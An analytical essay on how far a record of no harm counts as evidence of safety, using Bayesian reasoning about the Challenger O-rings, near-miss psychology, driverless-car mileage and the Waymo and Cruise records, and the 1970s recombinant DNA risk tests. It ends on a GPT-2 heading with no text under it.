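In March 1984, NASA and Thiokol analysed the damage and calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches cut away still sealed at a pressure higher than that in a firing booster. They concluded that they had a safety margin and that the problem need not delay any launch.

Officials later said another case of erosion had "a safety factor of three" because it reached only one-third of the depth at which a ring had failed in a test. Feynman thought this abused the term. If a bridge carries its normal load and a crack appears a third of the way through a beam, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design allowed for no cracks. The calculation of erosion was also rough. Some measurements were twice the values on the fitted curve, so erosion of twice the predicted depth should not have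 been surprising.

Flight 51-B took off in April 1985 and its crew returned safely, but one of its first O-rings had never sealed. Gas had eroded that ring by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum of 0.090 inches, which was based on the assumption that the ring would seal. Gas had also begun to erode the second ring, which held.

A simple model shows how to weigh an escape like that. Suppose that the only way to lose a shuttle is for both seals in a joint to fail, one after the other. The managers' 1 in 100,000 could then mean that the first seal fails once in 1,000 flights, and that the second fails in one of every 100 such cases. The engineers' 1 in 100 could mean that the first fails once in 20 flights, and the second in one of every five such cases. The chance that on a given flight the first seal fails and the second holds is

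- on the engineers' estimate: 1/20 × 4/5 = 0.04
- on the managers' estimate: 1/1,000 × 99/100 ≈ 0.001

The escape is about 40 times as likely if the engineers are right, so it should raise a 30% belief in their figure to about 95%. This combines the failure of the first seal, which favours the engineers by 50 to 1, with the success of the second, which has a likelihood ratio of 0.81. People who said "it held" were right that the second seal's success is evidence for the managers, but it is weak evidence.

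### How the damage became acceptable

After engineers examined the seals from 51-B, Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at Marshall, placed a formal constraint on further launches. He then waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's. He told the commission that the constraint required reviewers to check whether the latest damage was within their "experience base". Each safe return with worse damage enlarged that base, so reviewers judged the next case by a more lenient standard.

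The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalisation of deviance in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. She described a repeating cycle in which engineers found something the design did not predict, treated it as a possible danger, analysed it, concluded that the risk was acceptable and officially recorded that conclusion. After the shuttle flew and returned, the group treated the deviation as normal. Vaughan argued that managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures in a culture that took production pressure for granted, rather than knowingly breaking rules and risking lives to keep to a schedule. She also argued that the warning signs looked weaker at the time than they do in hindsight. The seal problems were indeed intermittent, and two consecutive flights in late 1984 had none.

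Not everyone had accepted the damage. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote to his vice-president that if a field joint failed as the joint on 51-B had, it would be a "jump ball" whether the backup seal held. He warned of a catastrophe with loss of life. Vaughan explains more convincingly why the group kept flying in 1984 than why it kept flying after that letter.

Feynman saw the same drift in the main engines, where inspectors kept finding cracks in turbine blades. The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft engines, counted a cracked blade as a failure. Some at NASA proposed counting only a broken blade as a failure. No engine had ever failed by that definition, though the blades were no stronger than before.

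### Experiments on near misses

People often find a lucky escape reassuring, as NASA's managers did. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. Some read that the manager's decisions had led to a successful mission, some that they had led to a failure, and some that only luck had prevented a failure. Participants rated the lucky manager much like the successful one, and both differently from the one who failed. Only luck separated the near miss from the failure, so a fair judge would have rated those two managers more alike.

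In further studies, people who learned of earlier near misses chose a riskier option than people who had no such information. Dillon and Tinsley's analysis suggested that these people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure, so they were not just updating sensibly on good news. A manager could therefore report the right probability and still act as though it had fallen.

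Expertise does not seem to prevent this. In studies described in Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security*, both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions against floods and hurricanes after a near miss. *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events* (Kirshner, 2021) attributes the effect to neglect of base rates, meaning that people give too much weight to the details of the recent case and too little to how often such cases end badly.

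People's response to a near miss also depends on how they interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people underestimate later danger when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses* explains that the same researchers call this a "resilient" near miss, and call one that people put down to dumb luck "vulnerable". People who see a near miss as vulnerable take about the same precautions as people who heard of no near miss. That is better than complacency, but too weak a response when the near miss is evidence of greater danger, as it was with the seals.

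Most of these results come from choices in imagined scenarios, and evidence from real life is less consistent. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter*, a study of agricultural students in Ireland, cites some earlier studies in which farmers became more cautious after a close call and some in which they became less cautious.

### When an escape is evidence of safety

Engineers could fairly object that machines are supposed to survive some damage, and that each time one does, they learn something about its strength. The two-seal model supports this objection in one situation. Suppose both sides expected the first seal to fail once in 20 flights and disagreed only about the backup. One side thinks the backup fails one time in five, and the other thinks it fails one time in 5,000. Both sides expected first-seal failures equally, so the only evidence that separates their views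 is that the backup held. If it holds once, the likelihood ratio is 0.8, which lowers a 30% probability that the backup is the weaker kind to about 26%. If it holds ten times, the probability falls to about 4%.

So an escape can be reassuring if the engineers had forecast the damage before they saw it. Repeated escapes are also more reassuring than a single one. Feynman accepted that NASA might be right about the turbine blades, because three engines had run for several missions' worth of time with a few cracked blades and none had broken. But if an engine in that state had a one in ten chance of breaking a blade, all three would still survive 73% of the time.

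Engineers can learn more from a test than from a lucky flight, because they can make the test harsher than normal use. In the 1977 water test, they pressurised the steel case to about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The case held, which was good evidence that it was strong enough, since a weak case would probably have burst. But the joint moved the wrong way, so the test was not evidence that the joint was safe.

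The conditions of past flights also have to match those of the next flight. Thiokol defended the joint by citing the Titan III, an Air Force rocket with a similar design, which had flown with more than a thousand such joints without a failure. But the Titan had tightly fitting insulation that helped keep the gas from the seal. The shuttle's joint was longer and bent more easily, and its rings had to take most of the pressure with only putty in front of them.

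## Driverless cars: how many safe miles show safety

Driverless cars build up experience much faster than the shuttle did. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would cover about 22 million miles a year. But road deaths are so rare per mile that even a fleet like this would gather evidence about them slowly. In the United States, 32,719 people died in crashes in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. By the end of 2015, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles without a death. Human drivers would have had about 0.014 deaths over that distance, so the clean record was almost no evidence about whether the cars would kill fewer people than human drivers do.

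### The 275-million-mile test

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, worked out how many miles would be enough. They wanted a test that a car as deadly as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of passing, which is the rule of three applied to miles instead of patients. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the distance to cover without a death is

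3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

The hundred-car fleet would need twelve and a half years.

Driving 275 million miles without a death would show only that the cars were probably no deadlier than human drivers, and cars that were safer than human drivers would often fail this test. Cars 20% safer would have a 9% chance of passing, and cars twice as safe would have a 22% chance. Even cars ten times as safe would fail about a quarter of the time. A realistic test therefore has to allow for some deaths and count them.

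Showing an improvement by counting deaths takes much longer, because the difference has to stand out from chance. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would have about 54 deaths on average, and cars 20% safer would have about 43. Totals of that size often vary by six or seven by chance, so the safer cars would have few enough deaths to show the improvement only about half the time. Kalra and Paddock calculated that raising this to 80% would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the hundred cars. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. The gap between the two averages grows in proportion to the miles, but chance variation grows only with their square root, so detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times the distance.

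Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would meet the same standard. The human record also changes over time. The American death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, and a car that only matched that rate would have been much more dangerous than the average driver in 2013.

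### Software that must almost never fail

Aircraft engineers had already faced this problem with far stricter targets. In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered flight software allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights, which means an average of about 10 billion hours to failure. Engineers testing one copy would expect to wait more than a million years to see a failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

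Testing can take impractically long even if developers fix each bug as it appears and project the fall in the failure rate. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an experimental program that failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes. But finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years, because testers find a bug only when it causes a failure, and that bug would hardly ever cause one.

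In the same year Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer should expect of a system that has run for t hours without failing. Suppose it fails at an unknown rate of λ times per hour. The chance of t hours without a failure is then e^(−λt). To represent an observer who knows almost nothing, they used a prior that treats every value of λ as equally plausible. Multiplying that prior by the likelihood, and scaling the result so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives a posterior of t × e^(−λt). The chance of s more hours without a failure is the average of e^(−λs) over that posterior:

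∫ e^(−λs) × t e^(−λt) dλ = t / (t + s)

When s equals t, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of running for another year without failing. A system must already have run for a billion hours without failing to have an even chance of running for a billion more.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is unrealistic, because it makes a rate between 1,000 and 1,001 failures an hour as plausible as a rate between zero and one. Another common prior, which gives more weight to low rates, raises the chance from 50% to 71%, still far below what an aircraft needs.

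An observer who already has good reason to trust the system can be more confident, but most of that confidence comes from the prior. In one example, a system must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and it has passed a 1,000-hour test. One prior that leads to a 50% chance after the test already gives a 46% chance before it, so the test adds only four percentage points.

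An even chance of failure is less alarming for a car than for flight software, because the car only has to do better than human drivers, while the software has to avoid failing at all during the life of an aircraft fleet. If a fleet of driverless cars covers 275 million miles without a death, the same prior gives a 95% probability that its death rate is below the human rate, and a 50% chance of at least one death in the next 275 million miles. Human drivers would have about a 95% chance of at least one death over that distance.

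### Starting from part of a prior

Developers know something about a car's safety before it goes on the road, because they run simulations and often add a simple backup system that can stop the car. But few people could justify a full prior distribution over the possible death rates, and when the data contain no deaths, the shape of that distribution can determine the answer, as it did for the contrast agent. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the part of the prior they can defend, and the method uses the least favourable prior that fits it.

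In the paper's example, an assessor wants to show that a driverless car is no deadlier than a human driver. Before the road test, the assessor is 90% confident that the car meets a stricter goal, a death rate at most a hundredth of the human rate. The assessor doesn't say how the 90% is spread below that goal or how the other 10% is spread above it.

The least favourable prior puts the whole 90% exactly at the goal, because among the rates that meet it, this one makes a clean record least likely. It puts the other 10% just above the human rate. If the car were much worse than that, it would probably have killed someone already, so a clean record would rule it out sooner. With only two possible death rates left, the update takes one line:

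posterior odds = prior odds × e^((h − g) × n)

Here h is the human death rate per mile, g is the goal and n is the number of miles without a death. The assessor starts 90% confident, or at odds of 9 to 1, and wants to reach 95%, or 19 to 1, so the odds have to rise by a factor of 2.11. That takes 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. An assessor who starts 10% confident needs the odds to rise by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles. One who starts 50% confident needs 273 million miles, close to Kalra and Paddock's figure.

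More clean miles support a smaller upper limit on the car's death rate. With the 90% starting point, 275 million clean miles would give 95% confidence that the rate is no more than about a quarter of the human rate, and 690 million would reduce that limit to about a ninth. The limit never falls below the goal, because the assessor gave no reason to expect a lower rate than that.

A single death greatly increases the number of miles needed to show safety. For a limit of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles, the assessor needs about 186 million miles with no deaths, or 3.9 billion with one. The increase is this large because the least favourable prior changes after a death. Under the new prior, a death would be extremely unlikely if the car met the goal, so it is strong evidence that the car did not. An assessor who finds this too harsh has to state and defend more of their prior.

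The method prevents an assessor from getting a reassuring answer from an invented curve, but it cannot correct an overconfident starting figure. Being 90% sure of a hundredfold improvement is a strong assumption to start from. One of the paper's authors acknowledged in December 2025, in the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence before it.

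### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo's driverless taxis had driven 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares their crash rates with those of human drivers of passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. The human figures come from police reports, and Waymo adjusts the injury figures for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

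| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 |
| Any injury, pedestrian involved | 93 | 7 |
| Any injury, cyclist involved | 65 | 9 |
| Airbag deployed | about 437 | about 80 |
| Airbag deployed, head-on collision | 13 | 9 |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 |

Injury crashes are common enough to show that the fleet has fewer of them than human drivers would on these streets. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would be expected to have 1,024 injury crashes and would have practically no chance of having only 183. There is also enough data to compare the fleet with human drivers on crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and on crashes at junctions. There isn't enough for head-on collisions, because a fleet no better than human drivers would have nine or fewer about 17% of the time.

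Waymo had no serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, so it lists the reduction in serious crashes as 100% in each city. The evidence for that figure is much stronger in Los Angeles than in Atlanta. Human drivers would have had about ten serious crashes over Waymo's miles in Los Angeles, and at that rate the chance of having none is about 1 in 20,000. In Atlanta they would have had about 1.9, and the chance of having none is 15%.

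Deaths are still too rare to show whether Waymo's cars are less deadly than human drivers, and Waymo's comparison counts deaths together with serious injuries. At the national rate of 2013, human drivers would have had about three deaths over 271 million miles. Waymo has now driven almost the distance in Kalra and Paddock's test, but the test requires no deaths and there has been at least one. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo taxi, fell into the road and died after another car hit him and drove off. Even if that were the only death in the record, a fleet as deadly as the average driver would have a 21% chance of having at most one death over that distance. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, so it may not be the right comparison for city taxis.

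The fall in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, since many of the same crashes cause both. It is weaker evidence about disasters with other causes. Kalra and Paddock mention cyberattacks, and a faulty update could affect every car in a fleet on the same day. Human drivers seldom all make the same mistake at once, so we can learn little about this kind of risk by comparing average crash rates.

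Waymo chose the methods for its own comparison, so an outside check is useful. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. The study covered about 50 million miles in four cities. Waymo had 81% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate of reportable crashes was 4% higher than the human rate.

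Companies must report even trivial crashes, so the researchers had to decide which ones an ordinary driver would have reported. They judged that only 22% of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles qualified. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the resulting crash rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. If Waymo's crashes were typical of the 736, about 70% of them would have had to qualify to erase its advantage, and reasonable disagreement about minor crashes could not account for a difference that large.

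Both comparisons use an average for human drivers that includes drunk ones. Kalra and Paddock cite a figure that 41% of fatal crashes involve alcohol, so a sober, alert driver would be harder to beat. Waymo's cars also drive only on city roads the company has already mapped, as analysts pointed out to Quartz (2026). Still, anyone who predicted that Waymo's taxis would injure more people than human drivers on these streets should now give up that prediction.

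### Cruise: one crash and an incomplete account

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. By autumn 2023 its cars had driven about five million miles without a driver, and Cruise was publishing comparisons in which its cars crashed less often than human drivers. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The car's software then misread the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

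At the rate Waymo estimated for human drivers in San Francisco, people would have had about two serious crashes in five million miles, with an 86% chance of at least one. The number of crashes alone was therefore not evidence that Cruise's cars were more dangerous than human drivers. But the car had driven on with the woman it hit underneath it, which a human driver would probably not have done. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change the software. It told regulators that without the change a similar crash might happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, so five million miles could easily have passed without one.

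What Cruise told officials did more damage. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, saying that the company had not shown it footage of the dragging at their first meeting and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise replied that it had shown the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired found that employees had tried to play the video over poor internet connections and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business the following month.

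A clean crash record is weaker evidence of safety if the operator doesn't report every crash. Suppose a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would be expected to have had five serious crashes by now. If its operator reports every crash, the chance of seeing no reports is 0.7%. If it leaves out half of them at random, the chance is 8%, which makes the clean record about twelve times weaker as evidence. Officials who discover one incomplete report therefore have reason to give less weight to all the operator's earlier miles without a reported crash, even if no crashes happened in them. Road injuries are hard to hide completely, because victims, witnesses and police make their own reports, but mileage is harder to check. According to ConsumerAffairs, Waymo discloses its mileage voluntarily, while other companies don't have to disclose comparable figures, so outsiders can't calculate their crash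 rates.

### When the car changes after earning its record

All these calculations assume that the next mile will be like the previous ones. But developers keep changing the software, and each new version could have a fault that the last one did not. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) holds that test miles support a claim about reliability only if the same version of the software drove them, and that each new version needs some road testing of its own.

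Zhao and colleagues point out that a car's failure rate can fall over a long run of updates even if some of them made the car worse, and that the next passenger's safety depends on the latest update. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that some large programs eventually reach a point where a fix is as likely to do harm as good. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running, so an ordinary test would not reveal a new fault of that kind.

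Developers sometimes cite a fall in "disengagements", the occasions when a human supervisor takes over from the car. Many of these are precursors that engineers can learn a lot from, but Zhao and colleagues argue that their rate is a poor measure of safety. Supervisors take over unnecessarily when they are nervous, and they miss some real dangers. They also pay less attention as the car improves, so disengagements can fall partly because supervisors miss more problems. A company that knows the public is watching this number has a reason to reduce it even if that doesn't make the car safer.

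To carry old miles over to a new version or a new city, a developer needs an argument that the car will be no more dangerous than before. Zhao and colleagues calculate how strong it must be. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough in their earlier example for 95% confidence that it is no deadlier than a human driver. The new version needs the following further miles without a death to earn the same confidence:

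- if the assessor is certain that it is no worse than the old version: none
- if they are 99% sure: about 19 million
- if they are 80% sure: about 170 million

If the assessor is 80% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, the new version needs more than the 69 million miles the old one needed. This is because the assessor had a strong reason to trust the old version from the start, and has a weaker one for the new version. In the least favourable prior, the remaining 20% is the probability that the old version was almost perfect and the new one is slightly deadlier than a human driver. Only miles driven by the new version can reduce that doubt, because an almost perfect old version would have driven any further miles cleanly too.

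Getting from 80% to 99% before the release is therefore very valuable. Developers can test the new version on every dangerous situation on record, keep each change small, and avoid changing the backup system that stops the car. A simple backup is easier to verify than the driving software, and it limits the harm a bad update can do.

The best evidence that driverless cars will be safe in a new city is a good record in several different cities. San Francisco's human drivers have nearly four times as many serious crashes per mile as those in Phoenix, yet Waymo had at least 65% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in each of its five areas. That makes a similar result likely in a sixth city with similar streets and weather. It is much weaker evidence about Minneapolis in January, because none of the five areas regularly has snow. The comparison also leaves out freeways, which are another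 new environment. In May 2026 Waymo suspended its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction zones, although federal data showed no Waymo incident linked to freeway construction in Phoenix.

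## Recombinant DNA: how a feared hazard came to be judged small

Recombinant DNA is a technique in which biologists join DNA from different organisms and usually put it into bacteria to be copied. In the early 1970s they had no known rate of harm to compare it with, unlike researchers studying driverless cars, who can use the crash rate of human drivers. Some of the scientists who developed the technique warned that it might create new diseases and asked their colleagues to pause. Within about five years, most of them thought the danger was much smaller than they had feared. They had good reasons to change their minds, but the lack of an outbreak in those years was one of the weakest.

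### Cancer genes in a gut bacterium

In 1971 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus, into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and makes cultured human cells look like tumour cells, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer course, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Some colleagues feared what Time's *Doomsday* called a "slow-ticking cancer time bomb" in the gut, and Berg postponed the experiment. Donald Fredrickson, who later issued the US rules as director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), tells the story in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991).

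By 1973 other researchers had found an easier way to join DNA, and many laboratories could soon have done similar work. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment:

- giving bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have
- joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

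For the feared cancers to occur, someone had to swallow the bacteria, the bacteria had to survive in the gut for a while, and the viral DNA had to escape, enter human cells and start working there. The committee did not estimate how likely this was, so its warning did not imply how many harms to expect by any given date.

### Asilomar and the 1976 guidelines

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed to resume most of the experiments, with precautions matched to the estimated risk of each. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) summarised the agreement, and NIH turned it into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

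Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes two kinds of precaution. Physical containment had four levels, from P1, an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through gloves fixed into airtight cabinets. Biological containment meant using bacteria that would struggle to live outside the laboratory. The basic choice was K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that laboratories had grown since the 1920s. For riskier work, scientists had to use versions of K-12 that needed nutrients scarce in nature and were vulnerable to sunlight and bile. NIH banned some experiments. Its rules applied only to research it funded, but other federal agencies adopted them and most companies followed them voluntarily.

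### Four years without an outbreak

By about 1978 researchers had completed more than 250 studies with recombinant DNA, and nobody had seen any harm. By the rule of three, 250 studies without observed harm put an upper bound of 1.2% on the chance of harm per study. A 1.2% risk would be alarming if the harm were an epidemic, and the calculation assumes that people would have noticed any harm by then.

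Any cancers caused by the research probably would not have been noticed by 1978. Suppose that 20 of the studies used genes that really could cause cancer, that each had a 1% chance of infecting somebody despite the precautions, and that doctors would have seen and traced one in 100 of the resulting cancers by then. The expected number of visible harms, m, is 20 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.002. A person who had given the warning a 30% chance of being right should still have given it almost exactly 30% after no cancers were traced to the research.

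An accident had provided more evidence about SV40 itself. In the late 1950s manufacturers grew polio vaccine in monkey kidney cells, and some batches contained live SV40. According to Fredrickson, scientists who reviewed the evidence in 1973 found no sign of increased cancer among the several million people who had received contaminated vaccine. But less than twenty years had passed, and a fuller study was still needed. The vaccinations also provided no evidence on whether bacteria would pass viral genes to the people carrying those bacteria.

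### What biologists learned about K-12

Opinions changed earlier because of what biologists learned about the bacterium, K-12. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts agreed that K-12 was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. K-12 cannot settle in the human gut. A bacterium also needs many genes working together to cause an infection, and a typical experiment added at most one gene to the thousands already there.

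Other findings made the new organisms look less dangerous and less new. In survival tests, the altered bacteria did not compete successfully with unaltered ones. There were also growing signs that similar combinations of DNA arise in nature.

These findings showed that an epidemic of altered K-12 was very unlikely. They were weaker evidence that bacteria passing briefly through the gut could not release a cancer virus's DNA into nearby cells, so researchers had to test that directly.

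### The polyoma tests

The NIH virologists Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe and their colleagues chose polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice and had never been linked to human disease. If bacteria carrying its complete DNA could cause a polyoma infection in any animal, they should do so in mice. An infection would also be easy to detect, because the virus multiplies and the mouse makes antibodies against it.

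The test itself alarmed people, and in May 1977 lawyers for an infant who lived near the planned laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, asked a court to stop it. In *Mack v. Califano*, Judge Smith (1978) let the test go ahead, partly because the scientists would work under P4 containment and use a weakened K-12 strain designed to die outside the laboratory.

The team first needed to establish that viral DNA could infect a mouse without the rest of the virus, and Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979) did so in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*. Injecting 0.0001 to 0.001 micrograms of the DNA was typically enough to infect a mouse, although the DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than whole virus. Mice that ate microgram quantities, at least a thousand times as much, did not become infected.

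The team then used a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that bacteria copy, to put the viral DNA into bacteria, and gave the live bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection. None of the mice became infected. In parallel tests, Chan and other members of the team put the viral DNA into a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, and gave mice either the phage or its DNA.

Inserting two copies of polyoma's DNA was a harsher test than inserting one. The DNA is a closed circle, and researchers have to cut it open to insert it, which breaks the sequence at one point. Two copies placed end to end contain one complete, unbroken sequence, which a mouse cell can turn back into a working circle.

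| What the mice received | Result when injected | Result by mouth |
|---|---|---|
| Viral DNA alone | Infection, 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficiently than whole virus | No infection |
| Live bacteria carrying viral DNA in a plasmid | No infection | No infection |
| Phage or phage DNA, one viral copy | No infection | No infection |
| Phage or phage DNA, two viral copies | At least 10 million times less infectious than whole virus | No infection |

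Putting the virus's genes into bacteria made them less dangerous but did not eliminate the risk. Double inserts could still infect mice when injected, but they were at least a hundred times less infectious than the viral DNA alone, and far less infectious than the virus itself, which laboratories already handled.

### Why a severe test counts for more than quiet years

Philosophers of science call a test severe if it would probably have exposed a fault had there been one. The polyoma tests were much more severe than four years of ordinary research because the team had raised every factor that determines m. They gave the mice the bacteria directly instead of waiting for an escape, so exposure was certain. They then examined every mouse for infection, which takes weeks to show up, rather than for cancer, which can take decades.

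Suppose each mouse given a large dose of the bacteria had a 20% chance of infection if the fear was justified. The chance that none of 20 mice would be infected is then 0.8^20, or 1.2%. Finding no infections would lower the probability that the fear was justified from 30% to about 0.5%, whereas the 250 uneventful studies barely changed it.

This argument depends on the injections of viral DNA alone. If that DNA had never infected a mouse, a clean result would have been almost certain whether or not bacteria could deliver the DNA, and the test would have shown very little.

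### How NIH relaxed the rules

NIH relaxed its guidelines in steps (Johnson 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*). In December 1978 it lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted some. In January 1980 it lowered the physical containment for many experiments with K-12, the host in about 80% of all studies. In July 1981 it exempted research with K-12 and a few other hosts.

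In 1981 David Baltimore, an organiser of Asilomar, and Allan Campbell proposed making the guidelines voluntary. In February 1982 NIH's advisory committee instead voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH funding and still required advance review of certain experiments.

The fear that declined most was also the one with the strongest evidence against it. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, judged in its 1981 report *Impacts of Applied Genetics* that the early fears about laboratory work had been overstated. It also warned that the lack of any demonstrated harm "does not mean that damage cannot occur", and reported agreement that some experiments, such as putting genes for known toxins into bacteria, should remain banned. The polyoma tests gave no reason to lift that ban, because a bacterium with a toxin gene could poison someone without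 passing on any DNA.

### One virus and a weakened bacterium

The tests covered one virus and mainly one kind of bacterium, and critics say the researchers chose an easy case. The historian Susan Wright found the transcript of a 1976 NIH meeting where scientists planned the experiment. Grist, in a hostile summary of her findings, quotes a participant who conceded that using known pathogens made more scientific sense but would take the group "politically in the wrong direction". Another participant called the choice "molecular politics, not molecular biology".

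This is a serious objection, because a test in weakened bacteria is a less severe test of tougher ones. Suppose someone thought there was a one in four chance that weakened bacteria would pass even if tougher ones carrying the same DNA were dangerous. The clean result in 20 mice would then lower their belief that the tougher bacteria are dangerous from 30% to about 10%, not 0.5%.

The objection is weaker for K-12, because the bacteria in the test closely resembled those in most laboratories. NIH also relaxed the rules for K-12 sooner and further than for most other hosts. Chan and his colleagues reported the infections from double inserts in the abstract of their March 1979 paper in *Science*, so Grist goes too far in suggesting that NIH kept the disturbing results out of major journals.

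### Precautions during the quiet years

Containment was in force during the years without an outbreak, so the precautions may have prevented the harm, a problem that also arises with Claude Mythos. This problem weakens the evidence from the 250 studies much more than the evidence from the polyoma tests. In those tests, sealed cabinets protected the people of Maryland, but the mice inside were given the bacteria. Only the weakened strain, a form of biological containment, could have protected the mice.

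Each time NIH relaxed the precautions, this problem shrank, because a further period without observed harm was better evidence about the technique itself. By 1983, according to Talbot, thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones with no demonstrated hazard, many of them under light precautions or none beyond normal practice. It was still too soon to rule out cancers that develop slowly, and the mouse tests remained the better evidence on that risk.

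Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, also notes that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the guidelines during the race to clone the insulin gene, and takes the race as a sign that regulation was weak. Because of such breaches, the precautions explain somewhat less of the lack of reported harm than they would if everyone had followed the rules.

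### Interests as well as evidence

In *Molecular Politics*, Wright treats American and British policy on genetic engineering as the outcome of a struggle among interest groups, including industry, universities, trade unions and public interest groups. Some of those involved had a financial stake. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, three months before Asilomar, and Herbert Boyer, one of its inventors, co-founded Genentech in 1976. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, and many scientists wanted to avoid a law.

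The dates give her argument some support. NIH published its first proposal to relax the guidelines in September 1977 and adopted a revised version in December 1978. The polyoma results came out in March 1979, and NIH did not propose a general programme of risk tests until that April. The published tests therefore cannot have prompted the first relaxation, which rested mainly on what experts believed about K-12.

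Those experts had real evidence, however, and later tests supported their view. Scientists' wish for lighter rules can influence which bacteria they test and how prominently they announce the results, and a reader should allow for both. Such interests may well explain why NIH acted when it did, but they could not have prevented infection in the mice, which stayed healthy.

### Fifty years later

Scientists and historians gathered at Asilomar in February 2025 for the anniversary of the 1975 meeting. Some of them held a mock burial of that meeting on the beach, according to a report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Capron, who attended in 1975, told Michigan Public (2025) that the dangers prompted the meeting but that participants were "mostly worked up about how exciting it will be to do the work". His recollection fits Wright's account better than the popular picture of scientists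 putting caution first.

Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, told readers who use insulin, which engineered microbes now make, that they should thank both genetic engineering and Asilomar. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argued that the meeting's legacy was its model of scientists regulating themselves, more than any specific rule. *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, in Rice Magazine, observes that people now invoke that model for each new technology, including artificial intelligence.

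Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) reports that Berg did not want to answer when asked whether he regretted raising the alarm. He had little to regret as a forecaster, because his committee had asked only for a delay until someone could assess or contain the hazard, and had not predicted a disaster. Its members would have deserved to lose more trust if they had kept giving the same warning about K-12 after the tests.

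## GPT-2: nine months without strong evidence of misuse

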